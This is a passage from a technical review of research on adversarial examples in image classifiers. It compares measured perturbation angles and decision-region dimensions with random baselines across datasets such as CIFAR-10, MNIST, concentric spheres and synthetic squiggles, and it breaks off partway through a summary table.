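Two of the three authors had already measured such regions without starting from noise. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took a training image of one class and a random flat slice of pixel space through it, then searched the slice for a point that the network assigned to another class. Two flat subspaces of an n-dimensional space generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least n. So if the search starts to succeed in slices with m dimensions, they estimate the dimension of the other class's region as n − m.

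For a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with success defined as a probability of 50 percent, all ten classes had measured dimensions above 3,000, out of 3,072 in the input space. Slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were therefore enough to find any class from an image of another. The agreement with the later figures is impressive because these searches started from photographs.

However, a high dimension on this measure doesn't imply that adversarial examples are close, because the method largely ignores distance. In its theory, the dimension depends on how many directions from the starting image lead to the region, no matter how far away the region is. With a two-class linear classifier, for example, almost every line through an image crosses the boundary somewhere, so a one-dimensional slice is enough to reach either class. Each class would therefore have an estimated dimension of n −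 1, even if the boundary were very far from all the images.

Across many networks of different widths, Fort and colleagues found that those with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and to 15 other kinds of image corruption. This makes sense, because a network that still recognises a cat under noise has a cat region that extends in all the directions the noise can take. Width may also contribute to the robustness, since wider networks had higher-dimensional regions. These networks had no adversarial training, so the result doesn't contradict the later correlation between robustness and lower-dimensional regions, but it does show that the correlation doesn't hold in general.

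A lower dimension also doesn't show that a network has learned the right concept. When Fort and colleagues trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, its class regions had fewer dimensions than those of a network trained on the correct labels, although it had learned nothing that would help it classify new images. Averaging several networks' predicted probabilities also lowered the dimension, but it improved accuracy.

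### The comparison with people

The estimates of thousands of dimensions for the network and about 20 for humans describe different kinds of set. The network's set contains every input that it would confidently call a cat, while the human set contains only photographs of cats that somebody took. But people also recognise cats in grainy photographs, and adding noise with as much total variance as the photographs themselves would raise a participation ratio of 10 to about 40. In the online critique, adding noise to pictures that still looked like their class to a person raised both estimates to about 250, which is roughly the participation ratio of the most robust networks.

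The later figure of 10 for photographs is more plausible than the participation ratio of 260 that Fort and colleagues gave for a CIFAR-10 class. If 260 were right, the most robust networks would already match photographs. But the same paper reports that about 98 directions hold 90 percent of a class's variance. The participation ratio can then be at most $98/0.9^2$, or 121, so 260 can't be correct under the usual definition. Fort and colleagues may have used the square roots of the variances, which are more even than the variances themselves and so give a higher ratio.

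Even in a fair comparison, ordinary networks would still differ from people. An ordinary network classifies almost any white-noise image as a cat after a small change to the image, whereas people don't see cats in white noise. Robust networks also accept some inputs as examples of a class when those inputs mean nothing to people. Reznik and colleagues note that when earlier researchers adjusted pixels directly to make two robust networks disagree, people often couldn't recognise anything in the resulting images.

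Their experiment shows that extra dimensions can't be the only source of disagreement between networks and people. They searched for disputed images by varying 130 numbers, 128 that control the picture and two that mix the target classes, so the images lie on a surface with at most 130 dimensions. People largely agreed about these images, and the majority view of other participants predicted an individual's choice 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time. Yet even the robust networks that weren't used to make the images agreed with people less often than people agreed with one another. Shrinking a network's cat region to the right number of dimensions would not correct its boundary between cats and dogs within those dimensions.

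## Are adversarial perturbations more orthogonal to the manifold than chance?

Several of these explanations predict that adversarial perturbations point mostly off the image manifold, and they do. But so do most random directions in a high-dimensional space, so a better test is whether adversarial perturbations point off the manifold more than random ones do.

### The random baseline

The projection ratio R is the length of a perturbation divided by the length of its on-manifold part. If θ is the angle between the perturbation and the manifold, then R = 1/cos θ. A perturbation along the manifold has an R of 1, and R grows without limit as θ approaches 90 degrees.

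Let r be a random vector with n independent, normally distributed entries of variance 1. Its distribution stays the same when the axes rotate, so we can turn them until the first k run along the manifold. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|r\|_2^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}[r_i^2] = n$$

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|r_{\mathrm{on}}\|_2^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}[r_i^2] = k$$

$$R = \frac{\|r\|_2}{\|r_{\mathrm{on}}\|_2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{k}}$$

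For CIFAR-10, with n = 3,072, a random vector has an R of about 12.4 (an angle of 85 degrees) if k is 20, and 4.9 (78 degrees) if k is 128. Shamir and colleagues give the same derivation but call $\sqrt{n/k}$ an upper bound on the average R. It is a lower bound, though the gap is small. With n = 784 and k = 16, the formula gives 7 and the exact average is 7.3.

Some measures of orthogonality barely differ between random and adversarial vectors. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) conclude that adversarial examples leave the manifold almost orthogonally, because their distance from it is about the same as the length of the perturbation. But for a random vector with an R of 5, that distance is already 98 percent of the length.

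### Real images against the baseline

Shamir and colleagues measured R for one network on each of three datasets. They encoded a test image with an autoencoder, slightly changed each of the k latent entries in turn, and decoded the results. The k resulting changes to the image span the on-manifold directions at that point. They then used PGD under an L2 limit to find an adversarial perturbation, stopping as soon as the label changed, and projected the perturbation onto those directions.

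| Images | k | R by chance | Measured R | Angle by chance | Measured angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 7 | 3.68 | 82° | 74° |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 78° | 80° |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 6.48 | 5.5 | 81° | 80° |

On MNIST and ImageNet, the adversarial perturbations are less orthogonal to the manifold than random vectors are. On CIFAR-10 they are more orthogonal, but only by about 1.5 degrees. These differences are small but probably not due to chance, because all three measured averages of R fall outside the range that would contain 95 percent of random perturbations. That range is 5.1 to 10.3 on MNIST, 4.4 to 5.5 on CIFAR-10, and 6.3 to 6.6 on ImageNet.

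Shamir and colleagues recognise that only a value above the baseline shows a preference for off-manifold directions. They suggest that the MNIST value doesn't exceed the baseline because a linear classifier can already sort the digits well. They don't explain the ImageNet result.

The quality of the autoencoder limits what we can conclude from these numbers. If its on-manifold directions were random, the measured R would equal the chance value regardless of how the network behaved. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images lie far from the learned surfaces, so errors in the estimated directions could be hiding a stronger tendency for perturbations to point either along the manifold or away from it. The CIFAR-10 result also depends on all 128 latent entries affecting the image independently. If only 98 of them did, the chance value would rise to 5.6 and the one exception would disappear.

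We also can't compare the measured 5.59 with the chance value of 12.4 for k = 20. If the surface had fewer dimensions, less of the adversarial perturbation would lie along it, so the measured R would rise too.

### One measurement seen three ways

Shamir and colleagues also restricted PGD to on-manifold or off-manifold steps and compared how far each version had to move the image to make it adversarial, and they measured how much of a perturbation's effect on the scores came from its on-manifold part. R almost entirely determines both results if the decision boundary is roughly flat near the image.

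Let g be the gradient of the network's lead for the correct class. If the boundary is flat, the shortest perturbation that reaches it points along −g, and for a given lead its length is inversely proportional to the length of g. The on-manifold part of g has length $\|g\|_2/R$, so the shortest perturbation confined to the manifold is R times as long as the unrestricted one. The off-manifold part has length $\|g\|_2\sqrt{1-1/R^2}$, so the shortest perturbation confined to off-manifold directions is $1/\sqrt{1-1/R^2}$ times as long as the unrestricted one. The on-manifold part of the unrestricted perturbation accounts for $1/R^2$ of the reduction in the lead.

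The table compares these predictions, calculated here from the published values of R, with the published measurements.

| Quantity | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-manifold attack, predicted distance | 3.68 times | 5.59 times | 5.5 times |
| On-manifold attack, measured distance | 3.64 times | 6.23 times | 5.70 times |
| Off-manifold attack, predicted extra distance | 4% | 2% | 2% |
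| Off-manifold attack, measured extra distance | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| On-manifold share of the effect, predicted | 7% | 3% | 3% |
| On-manifold share of the effect, measured | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| On-manifold share for a random perturbation direction | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The agreement is good evidence that the boundaries are nearly flat over these distances, but the extra measurements add little evidence about orthogonality. Shamir and colleagues correctly take the tiny on-manifold effects as a sign that networks switch labels mainly in response to off-manifold changes. But on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the effects are about as large as a gradient in a random direction would give. On MNIST, the effect is four times as large as a random gradient would give.

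A random subspace provides a baseline for the distances as well. By Fawzi and colleagues' rule for flat boundaries, the nearest adversarial example in a random 16-dimensional subspace of MNIST should be about 7 times as far away as the nearest one overall. On the manifold, which has the same number of dimensions, it is only 3.64 times as far, so adversarial examples are closer than chance would predict. On CIFAR-10 they are somewhat farther than chance would predict, at 6.23 times the unrestricted distance compared with 4.9 for a random subspace.

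### Circles in more and more dimensions

The same check changes the interpretation of an experiment in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked networks trained on their two concentric circles and measured the angle between each perturbation and the off-manifold directions. An angle of zero means the perturbation is exactly orthogonal to the circle. They report the share of perturbations within 10 degrees of orthogonal, averaged over 20 trained networks. The chance figures follow from the distribution of a random vector.

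| Codimension | Perturbations within 10° of orthogonal | Random vectors within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | 99.99% |

In codimension 1, adversarial perturbations are much more orthogonal to the manifold than chance would predict, but the task requires this. Each circle has a single label, so a perfect classifier's output would never change along it, and the only off-manifold direction points straight towards or away from the other class. Such a perturbation is orthogonal to the manifold but nothing like noise.

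As the codimension rises to 500, the share of adversarial perturbations within 10 degrees of orthogonal to the manifold stays near 90 percent, while the share expected by chance rises from 11 percent to almost 100. The perturbations are therefore much more orthogonal than chance in low codimension, but not in codimension 500. There, a typical random vector is within about 3 degrees of orthogonal, and only about one in 10,000 is more than 10 degrees away, compared with 7 percent of the adversarial perturbations. For some points, then, the perturbation is less orthogonal than a typical random vector.

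### Leaking gradients

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds*, avoid the need for an autoencoder by using principal components. These are the perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ in which the dataset varies, ordered from the most variance to the least. The share of a gradient g within the top m components is

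$$\alpha_m(g) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} (g \cdot v_i)^2}{\|g\|_2^2}$$

and a random vector has an average share of m/n. "Gradient leaking" is their name for a gradient that lies mostly off the manifold. They argue that it happens because training favours faint patterns that separate the classes well.

Their CIFAR-10 figures for two network designs, split into bands, look like this:

| Components, by variance | Share of all directions | Share of DenseNet's gradient | Share of Wide-ResNet's gradient |
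|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 300 | 9.8% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| 301 to 800 | 16.3% | 23.3% | 29.6% |
| 801 to 3,072 | 74.0% | 72.7% | 64.8% |

The top 300 components hold 97 percent of the variance in the images but only about half the share of the gradient expected by chance, so the gradient is more orthogonal to them than a random direction would be. The gradient is concentrated in the middle band of components, which holds 1.4 to 1.8 times its chance share, rather than in the directions in which images vary least.

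On ImageNet, by contrast, the gradients of four ordinary networks are less orthogonal than chance to the directions in which photographs vary most. The top 400 components hold 90 percent of the variance but make up only 0.27 percent of the 150,528 directions. They contain between 1.1 and 2.1 percent of each network's gradient, which is four to eight times the share expected by chance. About 98 percent of the gradient still lies outside them.

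Image resolution may explain the difference. Large images have a huge number of directions that change only very fine detail, and a network that responds little to these will appear to have a preference for the others. So even the preference per direction depends on the number of pixels.

Li and colleagues also tried to stop the leak. They trained networks on images from which they had removed all but the top components. In a stronger version, they then added random noise along the next ten components, at ten times the natural spread. They tested every network on ordinary, unprocessed images. The results for DenseNet were:

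| Training | Error on unaltered images | Gradient in top 300 components | Average L2 distance to an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.9% | 4% | 0.090 |
| Top 300 components only | 11.7% | 71% | 0.256 |
| Top 300 components plus noise | 16.5% | 94% | 0.308 |
| TRADES, a form of adversarial training | 21.2% | 42% | 0.664 |

Turning the gradient towards the top components roughly tripled the distance an input had to move to fool the network. TRADES more than doubled that distance again, although far less of the TRADES network's gradient lay in those components. The gradient's length matters as well as its direction, and the TRADES network's average gradient was less than a sixth as long as that of the network trained with noise.

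### The middle components

Mouton (2024) found the same middle band in more detail in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*. He studied twelve networks trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN or CINIC-10, a larger set of similar small photographs. For each of 10,000 images per network, he found a nearby point on the decision boundary and wrote the perturbation as a sum of principal components. He then took the absolute values of each perturbation's components, divided them by the largest, and calculated each component's share of the total.

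The components that together explain 70 percent of the variance accounted for only about 1 percent of the perturbation. The components that explain the next 29 percent of the variance had the largest individual shares. The remaining components, which explain the last 1 percent of the variance, had small individual shares but together accounted for between 40 and 80 percent of the perturbation.

According to Li and colleagues' variance figures, directions in which images hardly vary make up between 74 and 90 percent of all directions in CIFAR-10. The last figure, a share of 40 to 80 percent, is therefore mostly at or below chance and doesn't indicate a strong preference for these directions. Adding up absolute sizes instead of squares also exaggerates the contribution of many tiny components.

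The middle band is a plausible place for non-robust features. Images vary enough along these directions for a network to learn from them, but little enough that a small step can reverse the pattern. Mouton leaves open whether the middle components contain such features. He also suggests that perturbations transfer between networks because their shares are distributed similarly. However, his method discards the signs, so two perturbations with identical shares could point in opposite directions.

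It is less clear that the middle band lies off the manifold. Mouton interprets it that way on the condition that the top components approximate the manifold well, but principal components, like the directions Jetley and colleagues used, are the same for every image, while on-manifold directions vary from image to image. For example, moving an object slightly to the left produces another realistic image, but the difference between the two images is concentrated at the object's edges and includes a lot of fine detail.

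### Gradients that start at chance

Estimating the on-manifold directions separately at each image avoids this problem. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, did this for six image datasets, including handwritten characters, CIFAR-10 and medical images. To learn when gradients explain a network's decisions well, they measured the fraction of the gradient's length that lies along the manifold. This fraction is 1/R, and its chance value is about $\sqrt{k/n}$.

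One of the datasets was a set of digits produced by a generative model, with 1,024 pixels and exactly 10 on-manifold dimensions. The fraction of an ordinary network's gradient that lay along the manifold averaged 0.31, compared with 0.1 by chance. That corresponds to an angle of about 72 degrees from the manifold, compared with 84 for a random vector. The average fraction was above chance on all six datasets.

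On CIFAR-10, Bordt and colleagues trained the classifier on reconstructions from an autoencoder with 144 latent entries, not on the original images. In one of their experiments, the gradients had an average fraction of 0.27, above the 0.22 expected by chance. Shamir and colleagues found a fraction below chance on the same dataset, about 0.18 compared with 0.20. The training images may explain the difference, since reconstructions lack the faint off-manifold patterns that photographs contain. Bordt and colleagues also measured the gradient of the winning class's score alone, while an attack follows the difference between two scores.

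On the generated digits, the fraction started at the chance value, rose quickly early in training, and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where the gradient leaked least after one epoch and more and more after that.

This fits the way networks learn. Random starting weights contain no information about the manifold, and training strengthens the network's response to patterns that vary a lot before patterns that vary less. Bordt and colleagues found that networks trained on random labels also learned some of the manifold's structure, so the early alignment doesn't depend entirely on the labels.

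A network's accuracy doesn't determine the direction of its gradients relative to the data manifold. Bordt and colleagues prove that on some datasets, a network with no test errors has gradients exactly along the manifold at almost half of the points and exactly orthogonal to it at almost half.

### When the two parts work together

*A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* shows that testing the on-manifold and off-manifold parts of perturbations separately can miss nearly every error. It compares three risks, each the share of data points that have an error within a distance ε. The total risk covers all perturbations, the on-manifold risk covers only those that stay on the manifold, and the off-manifold risk covers only those exactly orthogonal to it.

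In the paper's example, the data fill a line segment of length 1 in the plane, and every point has the same label. The classifier is right everywhere on the segment, so its on-manifold risk is zero. Its boundary lies at height 1 above the segment, except in N dips, where it drops to ε/2. Each dip is $1/N^2$ wide, so together they cover 1/N of the segment. A step of length ε straight up crosses the boundary only inside a dip, so the off-manifold risk is 1/N.

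When N is large enough, every point has a dip within $\sqrt{3}\,\varepsilon/2$ to one side. Moving that far sideways and ε/2 upwards takes a total distance of

$$\sqrt{\frac{3}{4}\varepsilon^2 + \frac{1}{4}\varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon$$

so every point has an adversarial example. With 1,000 dips and ε = 0.1, the on-manifold risk is zero, the off-manifold risk is 0.1 percent and the total risk is 100 percent.

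The paper's abstract gives both partial risks as zero, but in the theorem the off-manifold risk only approaches zero. The difference matters because the paper also proves that this behaviour cannot occur when the off-manifold risk is exactly zero. In that case, for a small enough ε, the total risk is at most the ordinary error rate plus the on-manifold risk at a distance of 2ε.

Real networks don't seem to rely on such narrow dips. In the example, an attack straight up from a typical point has to travel at least ten times as far as an unrestricted one. Shamir and colleagues' off-manifold attacks had to travel only 1 to 3 percent farther than unrestricted ones.

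### Total effect or preference per direction

The claim that perturbations are "orthogonal to the manifold" can mean that nearly all of a perturbation's effect comes from its off-manifold part, or that networks are more sensitive in a typical off-manifold direction than in a typical on-manifold one.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give a definition that makes the difference easy to calculate. They add random noise u to an image and compare the effect of its off-manifold part with the effect of the whole:

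$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u_{\mathrm{off}}) - f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u) - f(x))^2\right]}$$

They prove that, as the noise shrinks, ρ equals the share of the squared gradient that lies off the manifold, which is $1 - 1/R^2$. The ratio of the off-manifold effect to the on-manifold effect is then $\rho/(1-\rho)$, or $R^2 - 1$. A network that was equally sensitive in every direction would have a ratio of $(n-k)/k$, simply because there are more off-manifold directions. For Shamir and colleagues' three networks, treating each perturbation as parallel to the gradient gives:

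| Images | Off-manifold effect relative to on-manifold | The same if all directions mattered equally | Preference per direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 13 to 1 | 48 to 1 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 to 1 | 23 to 1 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet | 29 to 1 | 41 to 1 | 0.71 |

The claim about total effect holds on all three datasets, but the claim about preference requires a figure above 1 in the last column, which only CIFAR-10 has. Bordt and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 suggest the opposite.

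This weakens these measurements' support for the dimpled manifold model. A boundary that closely follows the manifold should make the network unusually steep in off-manifold directions, but a boundary at a random angle would produce nearly the same values of R. The large total effect needs only a high codimension and a network sensitive to many of the extra directions.

Adversarial training can remove even the large total effect. Bordt and colleagues found that it raised the on-manifold fraction of the gradient from 0.31 to 0.68 on the generated digits. After this training, the off-manifold directions accounted for only about 54 percent of the squared gradient, although they make up 99 percent of all directions.

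## Experiments where the true manifold is known

Autoencoders and principal components only approximate the manifold of real images, so nobody can check whether a photograph, or a slightly altered copy, lies on the true manifold. Several groups have avoided this problem by writing the program that generates their data. They then know which inputs the program can produce and which directions stay on the manifold, and in the best cases they can compute the correct label at any point. But artificial data may lack things that matter in photographs, such as sensor noise or faint patterns that differ between classes.

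### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell which of two spheres a point lies on. The spheres share a centre in 500-dimensional space and have radii 1 and 1.3, and each point is equally likely to come from either. A perfect classifier only has to check whether a point's distance from the centre is above a value between the two radii, such as 1.15.

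The main network had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units and trained on 50 million different points. It then classified 20 million new points without error.

"Adversarial Spheres" searched for errors on the manifold with a modified version of PGD that rescaled the point to its original length after every step. This keeps the point on its own sphere, so its correct label can't change. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere.

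Gilmer and colleagues compare this distance, 0.18, with 1.25, the distance between the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere. The gap between the spheres is a better comparison. Because it is only 0.3, even the best possible classifier changes its answer after a step of 0.15 straight outwards, so errors 0.18 away are not unusually close. It is surprising that these errors exist at all, since the right answer is the same everywhere on the sphere and the network classified 20 million random points correctly.

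High dimension explains how errors can be so rare and still be near most points. If a classifier labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly (at least half), Gilmer and colleagues prove that the average distance to its nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The proof starts from a known result that, of all error regions on a sphere with a given probability, a cap has the largest average distance from points on the sphere. A cap is the part of the sphere where one coordinate exceeds some height h. On a sphere of radius 1, that coordinate is roughly normally distributed with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a cap with probability 1 − p starts at $h = \Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$. Most points have a coordinate close to zero, so they are about h away from the cap. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1 percent, the average point is within about 0.10 of an error. The formula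 for h is the same as Ford and colleagues' formula for noisy images, with $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the size of the noise.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and found that the average distance was close to this limit whenever the error rate was high enough to measure. Their main network fell short of the limit. If its errors formed a single cap 0.18 away, that cap would contain a few hundred of the 10 million test points on the inner sphere, but the network classified all of them correctly. Its errors must therefore be spread out so that they lie closer to typical points than a single cap of the same size would.

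A simpler network shows where such errors can come from. Its hidden units square their inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is right everywhere if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2$, or 0.59, and 1. After training on 50 million points, all 500 did. After training on one million, at least 325 were outside the range, yet the network still made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so the sum depends almost entirely on the average of the $\alpha_i$, and values that are too high cancel values that are too low. An attacker can shift the point's length into the coordinates where $\alpha_i$ is too high, and the errors then add up.

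Training can create such errors. When Gilmer and colleagues started this network from correct values of every $\alpha_i$, further training lowered the average loss but pushed some $\alpha_i$ out of range, and the attack found errors after 1,000 steps.

The spheres experiment disproves the claim that adversarial examples must lie off the manifold. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) also concludes that they need not lie in regions of low probability, as Szegedy and colleagues had proposed. But the spheres are a poor model of the k-manifold assumption, because k is 499 and the codimension is one. The only off-manifold direction points straight towards or away from the other class, so the experiment can't test whether having thousands of off-manifold directions makes a network fragile.

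Gilmer and colleagues also checked whether their theorem could explain the errors of a real digit classifier. They constructed a region that contains 1 percent of MNIST digits but is, on average, 6.59 away from a digit. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7 percent had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. A network with that error rate could in principle be far more robust, so the error rate alone doesn't explain why the errors are so close. Unlike points on the spheres, digits vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others. Gilmer and colleagues found another region, along a direction of low variance, that contains only one digit in 10,000 but is on average 0.084 away from a digit, which shows that errors in such directions can be both very rare and very close.

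### Letters made with six numbers

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* uses a manifold with far fewer dimensions. Stutz, Hein and Schiele made a dataset called FONTS by writing a generator that shifts, shears, scales and rotates the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. Six numbers control these changes, so the images of each letter in each font form a six-dimensional surface, with codimension 778, in the 784-dimensional space of 28 by 28 pixel images.

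They trained small convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 of these images and attacked them with a form of PGD that could change each pixel by up to 0.3. To measure how far an adversarial example $\tilde{x}$ had moved off the manifold, they searched for the closest image that the generator g could make:

$$\min_z \|\tilde{x} - g(z)\|_2$$

The search varied the six numbers z within their permitted ranges and kept the letter and font fixed. It nearly always returned to the original image, so the distance to the manifold was almost the full length of the perturbation. Stutz and colleagues therefore describe adversarial examples as leaving the manifold almost orthogonally, though a random perturbation would also have an orthogonal component about 99.6 percent as long as the whole perturbation.

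The true manifold is unknown for handwritten digits from EMNIST, a larger dataset similar to MNIST, so Stutz and colleagues approximated it near each test image by the flat subspace through that image and its 50 nearest neighbours. The result was similar, and the figure expected by chance is 97 percent.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect orthogonality. If the loss is constant along the manifold near an image, its slope is zero in every direction along the manifold, so its gradient must be orthogonal to the manifold. This argument requires the loss to be exactly constant, but training only makes it small. With two classes and the logistic loss, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the score multiplied by a number that shrinks as the network becomes more confident. A confident network's loss is therefore nearly flat in every direction, but the shrinking doesn't change the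 direction of its gradient.

Stutz and colleagues then searched for errors on the manifold by attacking the latent code instead of the pixels:

$$\max_{\zeta} L\left(f(g(z+\zeta)),\, y\right) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le 0.3$$

They count the result as an adversarial example only if y is still the most probable label under the true data distribution. On FONTS, they ensure this by keeping the letter fixed. On EMNIST, they train a separate generative model for each digit and assume that a model trained on 8s produces only 8s.

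These on-manifold examples exist, but they were much harder to find than ordinary ones. The changes are visually meaningful: letters in FONTS rotate or slant, and a handwritten 8 may lose its tail. Some of the FONTS errors may be reasonable, because the generator can rotate a letter by up to 90 degrees either way. An H on its side looks much like an I with serifs, but its label is still H.

As the number of training images rose, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks on FONTS hardly changed. This supports Stutz and colleagues' view that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors. So does the finding that training with on-manifold adversarial examples reduced test error on FONTS, most of all when there were few training images.

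Ordinary adversarial training, by contrast, needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images as normal training to reach the same accuracy. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the off-manifold patterns that the network also has to learn.

### Curves that may cross themselves

Even with 40,000 training images, a good deal of ordinary test error remains. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) examined what error would remain with almost unlimited data. Their dataset, Squiggles, contains 60 by 60 pixel drawings of curves, and the task is to decide whether a curve crosses itself. A person can do this by eye, and a program can compute the correct answer.

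Each curve is a sum of 300 waves:

$$\Theta(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{300} (a_i, b_i)\,\sin(\omega_i t + \phi_i), \qquad -2 \le t \le 2$$

The generator picks the 1,200 numbers in this formula at random, marks 100 points along the curve, and sets each pixel's brightness by its distance from the nearest of those points. The picture depends only on the points' 200 coordinates, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions and a codimension of at least 3,400.

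Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34 on about 66 million pictures, 55 times as many as in ImageNet, showing it each one only once. It classified 98.75 percent of new pictures correctly. Training on about 33,000 pictures gave only 89.35 percent, so the task needs a lot of data.

They attacked this network in two ways. One attack changed the pixels directly, by an L2 length of 0.15, which is less than one brightness step per pixel if spread evenly. The other changed the 1,200 latent numbers, so the result was always a genuine squiggle. After each latent attack, they recomputed whether the new curve crossed itself and compared the network's answer with the correct one.

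| Training | Attack | Accuracy at 60 by 60 | Accuracy at 120 by 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 98.75% | 99.59% |
| Ordinary | Strongest on-manifold attack | 94.8% | 98.62% |
| Ordinary | Pixels, L2 length 0.15 | 12.86% | – |
| With random noise | Pixels, L2 length 0.15 | 92.84% | 96.50% |
| With random noise | Pixels, L2 length 0.30 | – | 88.52% |

The latent attack's size is measured in different units, as a distance in latent space, but that doesn't explain the gap between 94.8 and 12.86 percent, because Kindermans and Staats tried nine latent sizes, from 0.01875 to 4.8. The attack caused the most errors at 0.075. Larger steps often turned the curve into a real member of the other class or made it easier to classify. The attack always pushed away from the original label, even when that changed the correct label. A search that avoided such changes might find more errors, so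 94.8 percent is best read as an upper limit on the network's on-manifold robustness.

The generator also let Kindermans and Staats measure how hard each picture is to classify. They moved from the picture through latent space until the correct label changed, and recorded the smallest step that changed it. They chose the direction with another network, trained on a different family of curves, to avoid repeating the errors of the network under study. Only 6 percent of ordinary pictures were within 0.01875 of the true class boundary, compared with 53 percent of the pictures the network under study got wrong. Errors found by the latent attack also tended to be close to the boundary, though not as close as ordinary test errors. Many are curves that a person would also find hard to judge.

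Pixel attacks, by contrast, worked on almost any picture, including ones with a large loop and an obvious crossing. So training on 66 million images removed most of the blatant errors on the manifold but left errors right beside it. This agrees with the FONTS result that more training data reduces only the errors on the manifold.

### Adding noise to the squiggles

If a network fails off the manifold because it had no training data there, adding off-manifold data should help. Kindermans and Staats added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel during training. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86 to 92.84 percent, and the remaining errors were mostly on pictures near the true class boundary.

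They say that leaving the manifold explains 92 percent of successful attacks, because noise training removed that share of them. This is a slight overstatement, since noise training makes a network less steep in all directions, regardless of why it was steep. But at least 94 percent of the directions in which the noise varies lie off the manifold, so the result is strong evidence that the network was fragile because ordinary training had taught it nothing about those directions.

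Training with noise did little to protect Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST networks, probably because the attack was much longer than the noise's component in the same direction. On the squiggles, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.08 in any one direction, so an attack of length 0.15 is less than two standard deviations long. By Ford and colleagues' formula, a flat boundary at that distance would cause errors on about 3 percent of noisy copies, which is often enough for training to push the boundary farther away.

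Unlimited data also helped. Every noisy training picture was new, so the squiggle network could not memorise them, as Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network seems to have done with its own.

Kindermans and Staats then doubled the resolution to 120 by 120 pixels, which quadruples n from 3,600 to 14,400. Ordinary accuracy and on-manifold robustness both improved, but the network trained without noise became easier to fool by changing pixels. With noise training, accuracy at an L2 length of 0.15 rose from 92.84 to 96.50 percent. However, the same change per pixel has an L2 length of 0.30 in the larger pictures, and accuracy at that length was 88.52 percent.

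This is a cleaner test of dimension than resizing photographs, because the curves still have at most 200 degrees of freedom and larger pictures add no new texture. The result resembles what Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found in photographs. But the drop from 92.84 to 88.52 percent may be partly due to how the generator draws lines. If they are still about one pixel wide, doubling the resolution at most roughly doubles the number of bright pixels. The drawing's L2 length then grows by a factor of at most about 1.4, while the attack's L2 length doubles.

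Kindermans and Staats don't expect noise training to keep working as images get larger, because the volume around the manifold grows exponentially and covering it takes more and more data. They also predict that networks trained on a larger and cleaner version of ImageNet would still have adversarial examples.

The perturbation against the ordinary network included a faint checkerboard across much of the picture, while the one against the noise-trained network concentrated on meaningful parts of the curve, as if to redraw it. Yet when Kindermans and Staats used the generator to split these perturbations into parts on and off the manifold, most of their power was still off it.

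This could happen for two reasons. First, at most 200 of the 3,600 directions lie on the manifold, so a random perturbation would have no more than 5.6 percent of its squared length there. Even if noise training had multiplied that share several times, most of the perturbation would still be off the manifold. Second, the generator draws every line with the same width and brightness. Fading a short stretch of line near a crossing would make sense to a person, but the generator can't produce the resulting picture, so the change would be off the manifold.

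### How common are errors on the manifold?

Gilmer and colleagues studied a network with no measurable test error and found an on-manifold error near typical data points. Kindermans and Staats, however, found few such errors in a network that misclassifies 1.25 percent of test pictures. A fourth experiment helps reconcile these results.

Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, used a 3D renderer to make half a million pictures of household and street objects. Between 21 and 54 numbers describe the camera and lights in each scene. Starting from a picture that a ResNet18 classified correctly, they searched for a nearby camera setting that made the network misclassify the object, whose true label doesn't depend on the camera. They found one in 71 percent of cases, with an average change of 1.83 percent of the camera's range.

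| Data | k and codimension | Training examples | Correct label after the attack | Ordinary test error | On-manifold errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric spheres | 499 and 1 | 50 million | Cannot change | None in 20 million | 0.18 away on average |
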